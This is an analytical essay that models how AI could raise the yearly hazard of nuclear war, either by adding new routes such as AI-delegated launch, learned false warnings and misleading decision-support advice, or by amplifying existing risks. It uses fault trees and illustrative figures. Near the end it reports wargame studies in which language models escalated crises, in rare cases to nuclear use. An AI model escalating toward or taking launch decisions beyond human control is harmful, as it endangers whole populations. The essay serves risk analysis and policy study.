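# New routes to nuclear war and amplified existing risks: two ways AI can change the probability of nuclear war

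## How the risk of nuclear war is measured and where AI enters

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. The chance that one of these states will do so depends on how often they come close to fighting and how well their leaders can tell a real attack from a false alarm. Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect both, and it can raise the risk in two ways that are easy to confuse. Two hypothetical cases show the difference.

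In one scenario, a state trains software to detect preparations for an attack by combining thousands of faint signals, from satellite images to fuel deliveries. While no dispute is under way, the software finds a pattern that no human analyst would have put together and rates an attack as nearly certain. The leaders cannot check the inference in time, and they launch in the mistaken belief that they are responding to an attack, starting a war.

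In the other, two rivals each fear that the other will soon gain a decisive military lead from AI, so both expand their arsenals and keep them on higher alert. Then a border dispute breaks out, like ones they have had before. Because both governments have less time to respond and more to fear, a crisis that would probably have passed ends in nuclear war. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace described similar pressures in a November 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, saying that AI could spur arms races, encourage riskier postures and force leaders to respond dangerously fast.

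The false alarm adds a danger that would exist even without crises. The arms race worsens the existing danger from crises, so the harm it does depends on how often they occur.

### Hazard and probability

Comparing the two requires a measure of risk. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography and has worked on nuclear risk for decades, uses a yearly measure in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*. He refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it means nothing without a stated period. The continuous version of his measure is the hazard, h, which is the expected number of nuclear wars per year, expressed as a percentage.

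Turning a hazard into a probability takes one short argument. Suppose the hazard stays constant, and cut a period of T years into n equal slices. The chance of getting through one slice without a war is about 1 − hT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − hT/n)ⁿ. As the slices shrink, that expression approaches exp(−hT). The probability of at least one war in T years is whatever remains:

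P = 1 − exp(−hT)

At 1% per year over a century, hT equals 1 and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so P is about 63%. P is below 100% because each year's 1% applies only if war has not already happened.

Calculations are safer when done in hazards and converted to probabilities at the end, because hazards from separate causes can be added, unlike probabilities over long periods. For example, raising the hazard from 1% to 1.5% per year raises the probability over a century from 63% to 78%, not to the 95% that simple scaling would give.

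The hazard also varies over time. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955, although it made up only 0.13% of that time. That would make the hazard in that month about eighty times the average. The formula still gives the right answer if h is the average hazard over the period. Hellman uses a constant rate for future risk because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

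### An estimate of about 1% per year

In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, a submission to a study ordered by the US Congress, Hellman (2020) estimated the probability of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% per year. He considered different powers of ten and ruled out the implausible ones. At 10% per year, the world would have had less than one chance in 500 of getting through sixty years of mutual deterrence without a war, so that figure is almost surely too high. At 0.1%, current policies could run for roughly a thousand years before they failed, which Hellman finds too optimistic given the history of close calls. This leaves 1%, with a range of roughly 0.3% to 3% because the method only fixes the order of magnitude.

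The two halves of this argument are not equally strong, as the formula makes plain.

| Hazard per year | Chance of 60 years without a war | Chance of a war within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 94% | 10% |
| 0.3% | 84% | 26% |
| 1% | 55% | 63% |
| 3% | 17% | 95% |
| 10% | 0.2% | over 99.9% |

Sixty years of peace between nuclear powers are strong evidence against an annual risk of 10%, but only weak evidence for 0.1% over 1%. Hellman therefore needs other evidence for the lower end of his range, and he uses near misses.

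He compares each year to the toss of a coin that has so far always landed on tails, for peace. An observer can learn little about how the coin is weighted from a long run of tails, but can learn more by also noting the tosses in which it teetered on its edge. Engineers assess machines in the same way. Before its crash in 2000, the Concorde airliner had never killed a passenger, yet its tyres failed at ten to a hundred times the rate of the subsonic fleet, and more than a tenth of those failures punctured a fuel tank. The first two steps of the fatal sequence (burst tyre, ruptured tank, fire, crash) had already occurred repeatedly. An analyst could have seen the danger in advance by multiplying the known frequency of those steps by an estimate for the later ones.

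I would trust this method less for nuclear war than for aircraft, and Hellman concedes some of the reasons.

Crises vary in severity, unlike a cooling pump, which either works or fails, and it is often hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous. Human choices also matter at nearly every step. Even people in the same meetings in 1962 disagreed about the risk of nuclear war. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100, while Kennedy put it between one in three and even. Hellman adds that most of the roughly 1,000 people he has informally polled find 10% too high and 0.1% too low. This shows that an estimate between those two figures is a common intuition, which is weak evidence that it is right.

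It is also hard to identify every way a nuclear war could start. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) sorts possible nuclear wars into classes, including preemptive wars, in which one side strikes because it expects to be struck; escalatory wars, in which a conventional conflict turns nuclear; and misinformed wars, in which leaders act on a false warning or a faulty analysis. The committee does not regard its full list as exhaustive. An estimate of the total risk has to account for what the list omits and how the classes depend on one another, since a single war can belong to several of them.

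The significance of the estimate is also disputed. Hellman contrasts the views of two former US defence secretaries. James Schlesinger expected to need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while Robert McNamara thought that human fallibility combined with nuclear weapons would destroy nations. A risk of 1% per year supports McNamara's view, because a child born today would have a less than even chance of living out an 85-year life without a nuclear war. But the estimate is too rough to distinguish 0.5% from 2%, and a change due to AI could easily be smaller than that gap.

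### From a warning to an order

A false warning can start a war only by passing through the systems that connect sensors, leaders and weapons, which are together called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). *On the Precipice* (Peter Hays, 2026) follows American NC3 through an imagined Russian first strike.

Infrared satellites would probably detect the missiles first, from the heat of their exhaust, and ground radars would pick them up later. The system uses independent kinds of sensor so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Officers then hold a series of conferences to assess the warning, bring in the president and set out the options. If the president decides to strike, he proves his identity with codes from a card and chooses among the plans. Short encrypted messages carry the order to submarines, bombers and missile silos, where two people must act together.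 The system must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work without that order.

Decision time is the interval between the warning of an attack and the last moment at which leaders could still launch before the attack lands. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes of warning for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for some missiles launched from submarines or from within the region. Assessing the warning, holding conferences and sending orders take up part of this time.

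A state that plans to fire within that interval, based on what its sensors detect, has a policy of launch on warning. The alternative is to ride out the attack and then retaliate, which requires a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Submarines hidden at sea are the hardest of these forces to destroy. The United States deliberately leaves it unclear which course it would take.

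Leaders who trust their second-strike capability can wait to see whether a warning is real, but if they doubt it, they may conclude that they must use their weapons or lose them. Crisis instability is the condition in which both sides in a crisis have reason to strike first because waiting looks more dangerous. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* defines the opposite condition, strategic stability, as one in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by using force. Both definitions depend on what leaders believe, so leaders whose submarines are perfectly safe can still feel pressure to strike first if they think an enemy has found them.

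A false alarm in 1983 shows how these factors combine. On the night of 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when a new satellite system signalled the launch of an American missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new equipment, and ground radars showed nothing, so he reported a malfunction. Investigators later traced the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

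Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and the officers above him might well have waited for radar confirmation too. The incident can therefore be counted as a near miss or as a case of safeguards working, and the choice changes any risk estimate based on such events. It involved no AI in the modern sense. Machines have produced false alarms for decades, so one from an AI system is not necessarily a new kind of danger.

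### AI in and around nuclear forces

AI is now entering the kind of work that Petrov did. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Rana Agahi, 2026) explains that American early-warning systems already use partly automated software to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that estimates how likely a detected object is to be a missile, based on its shape and on how fast and how high it is flying. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for technology that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources and find connections that analysts might miss.

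Such tools could reduce the risk. Software that recognised sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov his decision, and Agahi suggests that AI could also spot a faulty sensor from unusual patterns in its readings. But detecting a launch is easier than knowing what it means, which takes political and military context that the software may lack.

On the decision to launch, Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), although its Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, was exploring ways to speed up human decisions. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on some, such as the cybersecurity of NC3, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence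 analysis, operations and office functions.

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* (March 2026), Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who worked on nuclear arms control, called the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) profoundly wrong. He argued that AI should be used throughout the warning and detection systems, but that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. Pranay Vaddi, formerly of the National Security Council, said in the same piece that how each country is integrating AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". According to a workshop report by the Federation of American Scientists (2025), participants broadly agreed that AI was already in parts of the command systems, mainly in early warning and signals processing.

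The evidence is thinner for other countries. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) draws on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. In China, a state missile manufacturer began work in 2015 on deep learning and on sensors that combine data from several radars, and an air force academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. Saalman also lists some Chinese missiles and bombers because AI would suit them, but this does not prove that they carry it. India uses AI in producing nuclear-capable missiles, but its officials avoid the subject. For example, a 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear".

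Much of the AI that affects the risk of nuclear war is used outside nuclear forces. The US military used it to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the 2026 war against Iran. RAND found that AI and greater connectivity are making non-nuclear command systems faster but also more vulnerable, which can raise the risk of miscalculation in a crisis. Nuclear and conventional forces also share some hardware. Hays notes that the satellites certified to carry American nuclear orders have mostly carried conventional traffic, so an attack on them during a conventional war could look like preparation for a nuclear one. According to Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, warned in August 2026 that adversaries could use AI to speed up targeting in ways that shorten decision times and make escalation more likely.

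The United States and China both affirmed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statements reveal little about the software that shapes the information those humans receive. The Pentagon classifies its rules for certifying NC3 systems. China publishes few details of its command structure, and Saalman finds its definition of "human control" unclear. She also notes that the United States issued no nuclear posture review in 2025, so it is uncertain whether its 2022 policy still stands. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often an AI-assisted warning system errs or how readily its operators would overrule it.

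## Adding a route to war and multiplying an existing risk

Even without those error rates, outsiders can still ask how AI changes the risk. In June 2025, Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) asked in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* whether military AI introduces new risks, makes existing ones worse or fundamentally changes the nature of nuclear escalation.

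Chernavskikh and Palayer explore whether AI adds new routes to nuclear war or amplifies existing risks, but they do not settle the question, and their examples support both answers. They expect AI to amplify the existing danger created when conventional and nuclear forces share hardware. They also write that escalation could begin with a fault in the AI system itself, such as a malfunction or a design flaw. This would be a new route, because a force without the system could not fail in that way.

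A SIPRI report from October 2025, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, groups the risks by what AI affects: nuclear command systems, the credibility of second-strike forces, and non-nuclear weapons. This grouping helps governments decide which systems to regulate, but it does little to distinguish new routes to war from existing risks that AI amplifies. For example, AI in a command system might produce a kind of false alarm that radar never produced, or it might only leave officers less time to check an ordinary one.

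Telling the two apart takes a model that lists the routes to war one by one. Researchers have built one for false alarms.

### A fault tree for false alarms

A fault tree starts from a disaster and traces backwards through the failures that could cause it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that logic gates connect these failures, and that analysts can use the tree to find the critical combinations and estimate their probability. An OR gate means that any one of the listed events is enough to cause the outcome, while an AND gate means that all of them must happen.

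In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler drew such a tree for the United States and Russia. They define inadvertent war as one that begins when leaders wrongly conclude that they are under attack and launch what they believe is a counterattack. The tree follows the procedure of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missiles, and they assume that Russia's procedure is roughly equivalent.

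| Step | What leads to it | Known record |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conference | One sensor system reports a possible launch | 43 to 255 a year in the United States, 1977–1983 |
| Threat Assessment Conference | A second kind of sensor agrees | None or two a year in the same period |
| Missile Attack Conference | NORAD has high confidence in the warning and briefs the president | None known in the United States; one rough equivalent in Russia, in 1995 |
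| Launch on a false warning | The president orders it before the time to decide runs out | None |

The alarm that Petrov reported as a malfunction in 1983 counts here as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference that did not escalate. The 1995 case reached the next level. Russian radars detected a Norwegian scientific rocket that looked like a missile from an American Trident submarine, and Russia's leaders considered a nuclear response before deciding against it.

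During a crisis, a false alarm needs less confirmation to be mistaken for a real attack. In a supplement to the article, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence. Positive indications from any two of the three justified high confidence that an attack was under way. If intelligence officers already think an attack is likely, a single faulty sensor can supply the second indication. NORAD also worried that saboteurs might disable a sensor, so in a crisis it was prepared to treat an unexplained outage as a sign of attack.

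The tree therefore has one branch for calm periods and another for crises. False alarms can arise in three ways. Most come from ordinary events, such as equipment faults or odd weather, that set off two kinds of sensor and reach the level of a Threat Assessment Conference. In a crisis, an alert from one sensor can count as equally serious if operators cannot explain it before the decision time runs out. A terrorist nuclear explosion could also look like an attack by the other country. For any of these alarms to lead to nuclear war, it must then rise to a Missile Attack Conference, and a leader must choose to launch.

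To put numbers on the tree, Barrett and colleagues treat false alarms as random events that arrive at a steady average rate. Rates under an OR gate add. If satellites cause four false alarms a year and radars cause six, there are ten in total. An AND gate thins the flow instead, so if one alarm in five passes the next check, two of those ten get through. Write xᵢ for the yearly rate of false alarms of type i, and pᵢⱼ for the probability that such an alarm passes condition j. The rate of inadvertent war is then

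x = Σᵢ (xᵢ × pᵢ₁ × pᵢ₂ × …)

Each type of alarm contributes to the sum its yearly rate multiplied by the probability of each step from alarm to launch. Suppose, for illustration, that there are two Threat Assessment Conferences a year, that one in a hundred leads to a Missile Attack Conference, and that one in three of those ends in a launch. That route contributes 2 × 0.01 × 0.33, or about 0.7% per year.

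Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it. A president might ignore almost every satellite alert but take very seriously the rare one that has survived two rounds of checking, and the formula should use the response to that rare alert. The calculation also assumes that the triggers occur independently. Barrett and colleagues suppose that terrorists would act during a US–Russian crisis only by chance, and they concede that this may be wrong.

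### How far to trust the results

Many of the inputs are barely known, so Barrett and colleagues gave each a range and ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from those ranges. The mean result was 0.02 per year, or 2%, and the median was 0.009. Ninety per cent of results fell between 0.0002 and 0.07, a 350-fold range. The mean is well above the median because a minority of draws combine several pessimistic inputs.

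Barrett and colleagues then repeated the exercise, assuming that neither country would ever launch on a false warning in calm times. The mean fell by about half, to 0.01, and the median fell to 0.003. Crises therefore account for about half of the mean risk, although they take up very little time. Barrett and colleagues put the chance of a crisis at an average of 2.7% per year and its length at 13 to 30 days, so the two countries would spend about 0.16% of their time in crisis, or an average of 14 hours a year.

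Dividing the crisis part of the risk by the frequency of crises gives roughly one inadvertent launch for every three crises. This looks too high, and much of it comes from a lack of evidence. No American or Russian leader is known to have faced a top-level false warning during a crisis, so Barrett and colleagues gave equal weight to every value from 0 to 1 for the probability that such a warning leads to a launch, which makes the average one half. For calm periods they had one case, the Norwegian rocket, and a single decision not to launch lowers the average only to one third.

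The launch probability multiplies every term in its branch. A reader who thinks leaders would nearly always wait can lower it from one half to one in twenty, which cuts the crisis part of the risk to a tenth.

The false-alarm data are also old. They cover seven years of American operations, and NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s. The absence of a war from 1975 to 2012 does little to narrow the range, because those 37 years would justify rejecting only a best estimate above 8% per year. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to put less weight on particular outputs than on ranges and trends. The median is close to Hellman's estimate of 1% per year, but this does not confirm either figure, because his covers every cause of a US–Russian nuclear war and theirs covers only false alarms.

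The tree leaves out several other routes to war. Its definition of inadvertent war excludes deliberate first strikes, in which leaders understand the situation and attack anyway, and launches that no leader ordered. The tree also has no branch for a conventional war that turns nuclear, and it covers only the rivalry between the United States and Russia. India and Pakistan, for example, fought in May 2025, and SIPRI describes an Indian missile strike on an air base close to Pakistan's nuclear command centres.

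Later work fills some of the gaps. Barrett (2016), in *False Alarms, True Dangers*, added a tree for a conventional conflict near Russia's borders. In one branch, American forces misjudge a target's importance to Moscow and deliberately attack it. The target might be a command post that Russia needs for its tactical nuclear weapons. In another branch, they hit such a target by mistake. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover all nuclear-armed states with 14 scenarios, supported by a list of 60 historical incidents. They gave no total probability because the figures needed to calculate it would have been largely guesswork.

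Their model is nevertheless simple at its core, where it adds two terms. The first is the rate of serious threats, such as wars and crises, times the chance that a threat provokes a deliberate first strike. The second is the rate of false beliefs that a nuclear attack is under way, times the chance that leaders act on such a belief. Baum and colleagues note that high tension between states raises all four quantities. If tension doubled each of them, the total would quadruple.

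### New terms and larger terms

A new route is a chain of events leading to nuclear use that could not occur without AI, and it adds a term to the sum. An amplifier raises an xᵢ or a pᵢⱼ in an existing term. For example, AI that caused more false alarms of a familiar type would raise an xᵢ, and AI that left operators less time to recognize them as false would raise a pᵢⱼ.

Governments were creating new routes to nuclear war before modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed its leaders. According to Barrett, sensors would look for the light, radioactivity, shock and pressure of a nuclear explosion. If the sensors detected these signs and the system lost contact with the leadership, an officer in a bunker could launch the missiles with little other information. Western analysts disagree about how much of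 this Moscow deployed. If the system was running, it created a new route to war, because a meteorite that exploded near Moscow and cut the bunker's communications could have led to a nuclear launch by an officer who had heard nothing from his government.

The formula for the total follows from the sum. Let rᵢ be the yearly hazard from an old route i, which is its rate times its probabilities. The background hazard, h₀, is the sum of the rᵢ. If amplifiers change the hazard from route i by a factor mᵢ, the old routes together contribute the sum of mᵢrᵢ. New routes contribute their own terms, whose sum is the added hazard, a. Dividing the new contribution of the old routes by their original total gives the multiplier:

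m = Σᵢ mᵢrᵢ / h₀

The total hazard with AI is therefore

h = m·h₀ + a

Statisticians who study disease and death also model risks as multiplied or added. *Effects of Life Table Models on the Evaluation of Excess Mortality* describes two models for comparing patients with the general population, in which the disease either multiplies the death rate expected for their age and sex or adds a fixed amount to it. Lin and Ying (1995), in *Semiparametric Analysis of General Additive-Multiplicative Hazard Models for Counting Processes*, showed how to estimate models that combine the two, using data from many individuals. For nuclear war, there is only one world to observe and there has been no such war since 1945, so researchers can't estimate m and a by fitting the formula to outcomes and have to study the separate steps instead.

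The running example uses illustrative figures, not estimates. The background hazard is 1.0% per year, the multiplier is 1.3 and the added hazard is 0.2% per year. The total hazard is 1.3 × 1.0% + 0.2%, or 1.5% per year. The excess hazard, which is the total minus the background, is 0.5% per year. Amplifiers contribute 0.3% per year and new routes contribute 0.2%.

The multiplier m is an average of the factors mᵢ, weighted by each route's share of the background hazard, so a multiplier of 1.3 does not mean that AI makes every old danger 30% worse. Suppose that escalating crises contribute 0.6% to the background hazard of 1.0%, and false alarms in calm periods contribute the other 0.4%. If AI raises the crisis part by half and leaves the false alarms unchanged, the old routes contribute 0.9% + 0.4% = 1.3%, and m is 1.3. If crises contributed only 0.4% and false alarms 0.6%, the same technology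 would have a multiplier of 1.2.

Because the multiplier is an average, it can also be unchanged even when one of the risks has grown. If AI raised the risk from crises by half but prevented three quarters of the false alarms, the old routes would contribute 0.9% + 0.1% = 1%. The multiplier would be exactly 1, the same as if AI had no effect on those routes.

AI effects that amplify risk multiply together when they act on the same route to war. Boshuizen and Feskens (2010), in *Fitting additive Poisson models*, give a medical example in which one exposure raises a baseline risk from 1 to 1.3 and another doubles it. A person with both exposures has a risk of 2.6 if the effects multiply and 2.3 if they add. Similarly, if one AI effect made crises 1.3 times as frequent and another doubled the chance of each crisis ending in war, together they would multiply the risk of war from crises by 2.6.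 If the two effects acted on separate routes, each would raise only the risk from its own route.

An amplifier cannot raise a probability above 1. If leaders in a crisis would already launch on half of the false warnings that reach them, as Barrett and colleagues assume on average, then changing that step alone could at most double the crisis risk. An amplifier also cannot raise a probability of zero. If leaders would never have acted on a particular kind of warning, and AI makes them willing to, it adds a new route to war.

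SIPRI's third possibility is that AI changes the nature of escalation, which might become so fast, or so dependent on software, that it no longer resembles anything in the Cold War. Such a change could affect how often nuclear wars start only by creating new chains of events that lead to war or by changing the rates and probabilities in existing ones. The formula doesn't cover changes in how destructive the wars would be, because the hazard measures only how often they start.

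One technology can affect both parts of the formula. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument that automated retaliation makes a country harder to intimidate, because its forces will strike back even if an attack destroys its command system. Barrett reports the related view that leaders who trusted Dead Hand would feel less pressure to launch on an uncertain warning. Such a system would raise *a* and lower *m*.

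If the background risk is 1.0% and AI adds a new hazard of 0.2%, AI reduces the total only if m, the factor by which it multiplies the background risk, is below 0.8. A supporter would therefore have to show that AI removes more than a fifth of the background risk. That is hard to show when the background risk is uncertain by a factor of ten, and when nearly all scholars in the debate, including the relative optimists, see substantial danger in taking humans out of nuclear decisions.

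### Three tests

In practice, analysts start with a worry about some use of AI and need a way to decide whether it adds a new route to war or multiplies an existing risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises two such worries: an AI race could speed up warfare and leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and it could lead states to delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI.

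Lost decision time is a clear example of an amplifier. A clear example of a new route would be a state giving AI attack-detection software permanent authority to launch, in calm and in crisis, based on inferences that neither older software nor a human analyst could have made. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that lost decision time accounts for the whole multiplier of 1.3 in the running example, and the AI launcher for the whole added hazard of 0.2%.

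*If the background hazard were zero, would the AI effect remain?* A background hazard of zero means that none of the old chains of events ends in nuclear war, although the missiles are still in place. (Scrapping the missiles would close every route, old and new, so the test would be uninformative.) Lost decision time would then add no risk, because no crisis or familiar false alarm could lead to war, however little time leaders had. In the formula, 1.3 times zero is zero. The AI launcher could still misread its signals outside a crisis, so its 0.2% risk would remain.

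Barrett makes a similar point about Russia. Fewer perceived crises would reduce the risk of a launch in response to a false alarm, but some risk would remain if Russia were willing to launch on warning in calm times or left Dead Hand switched on.

If the background hazard doubled from 1.0% to 2.0%, only part of the AI effect would double. The excess due to lost decision time would rise from 0.3% to 0.6%, because there would be twice as many dangerous situations for it to make worse. The launcher's contribution would stay at 0.2%, so the total would rise from 1.5% to 2.8%, a little less than double. This assumes that all the old routes double together. Otherwise their shares would change, and so would the multiplier.

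*A strategy for optimal fitting of multiplicative and additive hazards regression models* explains that when a patient's baseline hazard is very low, an exposure that multiplies it by a large factor still leaves it low, whereas an added hazard matters whatever the baseline. The effect of multiplying a risk also depends on the baseline in the false-alarm model. When Barrett and colleagues rule out launches in calm periods, the yearly risk becomes roughly proportional to the probability of a crisis, so anything that makes each crisis more dangerous by a given factor adds twice as much risk in a world with twice as many crises.

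One way to tell a new route from an amplified risk is to ask whether the chain of events would still be possible without the AI. This test needs no figures, so it is the easiest to use while estimates of the background hazard remain so rough. Lost decision time is an amplifier, because leaders would have more time without AI, but a crisis could still end in nuclear war, as it nearly did in 1962. The AI launcher adds a new route, since without it nobody would draw the same inference and no machine would act on it.

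Whether an AI that can launch weapons adds a new route to war depends on which people and equipment would otherwise have done its job. Engineers could build a cruder automatic launcher from seismometers and simple rules, so a critic might say that the danger comes from automation and has little to do with AI. If the state would have installed that cruder machine anyway, a launch without a human order was already possible, and only the errors peculiar to the AI count as a new route.

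The three tests agree in these two cases, but they can conflict when a route to war needs both AI and a crisis, as it would if the state switched on its launcher only when tensions were high.

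## New routes: automated warning, advice to leaders and delegated launch

AI could add three routes to nuclear war. A machine given the power to launch could do so without a human order. An automated warning system could report an attack that is not happening, and leaders could order a launch in response. Software that advises leaders could lead them to order a launch they would not otherwise have ordered. Each route adds a term to the estimate of risk, like the one Barrett and colleagues used for false alarms: a yearly rate multiplied by the probability of each later step.

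Nobody has measured these rates and probabilities, so the three worked examples below use invented figures. Their results add up to the 0.2% per year that the running example uses for new routes.

### A warning of an attack that is not there

Older warning software follows rules that engineers wrote, while a machine-learning component finds patterns in a large set of examples and applies them to new signals. No such set exists for nuclear attacks. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that engineers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, which makes a hidden flaw more likely. The software could do well on every simulation and still misread an event its designers never imagined. An adversary, or a third party hoping to start a war between others, could also feed it false signals.

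The route from such a mistake to war has three steps:

1. A harmless event produces signals that older software would have ignored, and the learned component classifies them as an attack.
2. Neither the other sensors nor the officers on duty expose the mistake in time.
3. The leaders believe the warning and order a launch.

The term is therefore

added hazard = new false alarms per year × P(checks fail) × P(launch, if the checks fail)

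Suppose, using invented numbers, the software raises one such alarm every two years, one in 25 gets past the checks, and leaders launch on one in 20 of those. The contribution would be 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1% per year. Extra alarms of a familiar type do not count here, because they raise the multiplier instead.

AI can also weaken the checks by making the sensors less independent. In the example, the one in 25 could come from two independent checks, ground radar and the officers on duty, each of which misses one mistake in five. If the same learned model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, its errors can appear in both. The radar then corrects nothing, and only the officers are left to catch mistakes. One mistake in five gets through, and the contribution rises fivefold to 0.5% per year.

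Officers may not reliably catch a system's errors either. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without examining it critically. SIPRI notes that militaries have had this problem for as long as they have had automated systems, but that machine learning makes it worse because operators find an opaque model harder to challenge. Even officers who fully understand a system may lack the time to check what it reports. Horowitz worries that a future officer in Petrov's position would defer to the machine, or that commanders who trusted the software completely would cut the number of watch officers until none remained to question it.

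High accuracy can make the bias more dangerous, because people misread what it means. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and that one real attack comes in a century. Over those 36,500 days, the detector would raise about 37 false alarms and one true alarm. An officer who knew that it caught 99% of attacks might feel 99% sure of any alarm, yet about 97% of the alarms would be false. Even the 99% figure would be a guess about real attacks, because the detector could be tested only on simulated ones.

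Horowitz expects overconfidence to be greatest early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. Later, users can come to distrust a system that has become reliable. If that is right, a learned warning system is most dangerous soon after it enters service. Automation bias would also increase existing dangers at that point, because an officer who has stopped questioning the screen will pass on a familiar kind of false alarm as readily as a new kind, and that part of the harm belongs in the multiplier.

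### What better detection could prevent

Software can also remove false alarms. Tired, angry and undertrained people make mistakes, as Horowitz observes, and algorithms might make fewer. Recognizing a launch sooner could give leaders back some of the minutes that faster missiles take away, and a chance to deliberate instead of reacting. Horowitz also doubts that militaries would fully automate early warning, because they test new systems strictly, want to keep control of their most destructive weapons, and have reason to train operators against automation bias.

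In the formula, better detection lowers *m* and new kinds of error raise *a*. In the earlier illustration, false alarms in calm periods account for 0.4 percentage points of a background hazard of 1.0% per year. A tool that prevented a quarter of the launches they would cause would lower the hazard by 0.1 percentage points, exactly offsetting what the invented warning system adds. A tool that prevented half of them would produce a net reduction of 0.1 percentage points per year.

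There is good reason to think that AI could help identify false alarms. Sensors record harmless events every day, and NORAD's old figures show dozens or hundreds of minor alarms a year, so engineers could train software to recognise sunlight, weather and failing components from real cases. Recognising an attack is harder, because nobody has data on real nuclear attacks.

These benefits have limits. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Delegating Destruction* that efficient data processing matters less against an adversary with a small arsenal, because there is less to process. Faster detection also helps only if officers use the extra minutes to check the warning. Horowitz concludes that the use of AI in nuclear systems is too recent for evidence to settle whether it raises or lowers the risk of nuclear war overall.

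### Advice that leads to a launch

Leaders learn about the world through staff, briefings and, increasingly, decision-support systems. SIPRI classifies these systems by function, and each type can mislead leaders in a different way.

Descriptive systems organise and present data. They can push a leader towards escalation without recommending anything, through the layout of a screen or the choice of a phrase. For example, an accurate map might show a rival's missile launchers leaving their bases but omit that they do so every spring for an exercise.

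Predictive systems work well where physics governs the outcome, for example when calculating where a missile will land. They are much less reliable at inferring a government's intentions from its actions, and those intentions are usually what leaders most need to know in a crisis.

Prescriptive systems recommend a course of action. If the model is opaque, leaders may get no usable explanation for its recommendation, and then they cannot tell whether it fails to account for something any diplomat would have seen. Systems that converse fluently make this problem worse because users easily overestimate what these systems can do.

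The chain from advice to war starts with a confrontation in which leaders or their staff use such a system. The system wrongly presents an attack as imminent or a nuclear strike as necessary. The staff pass this on uncorrected, and a leader who would otherwise have held back orders a launch. The term is

added hazard = confrontations per year × P(dangerous advice) × P(staff pass it on) × extra probability of launch

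The last factor is the difference between two probabilities. If the probability that a leader launches is 3% without the advice and 8% with it, only the extra 5 percentage points count. As an invented example, suppose such a confrontation happens once every five years, the system gives dangerous advice in one of every ten, and the staff pass on half of that advice. With the extra 5 points, the contribution is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05% per year.

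States differ greatly in how quickly they can launch nuclear weapons and in who must approve the launch. SIPRI notes that Russia and the United States can launch on warning within minutes, and that one person can give the order. China and India typically keep warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which would leave more time for someone to object to bad advice. In China, a collective body may also have to approve the launch.

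Human advisers can also misjudge an enemy or recommend a strike, so software that makes the same errors more often amplifies an existing risk. Software adds a new route only when it leads to a launch by reaching a conclusion that no human staff would have reached. The hypothetical software that wrongly inferred an imminent attack from thousands of faint signals would be an example.

### What simulated leaders can show

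Several groups have tested how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, behave in imaginary crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented nations, in rare cases as far as nuclear use. The best-known later study is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that the models in it reached for the nuclear trigger "95% of the time", which is not quite what Payne found.

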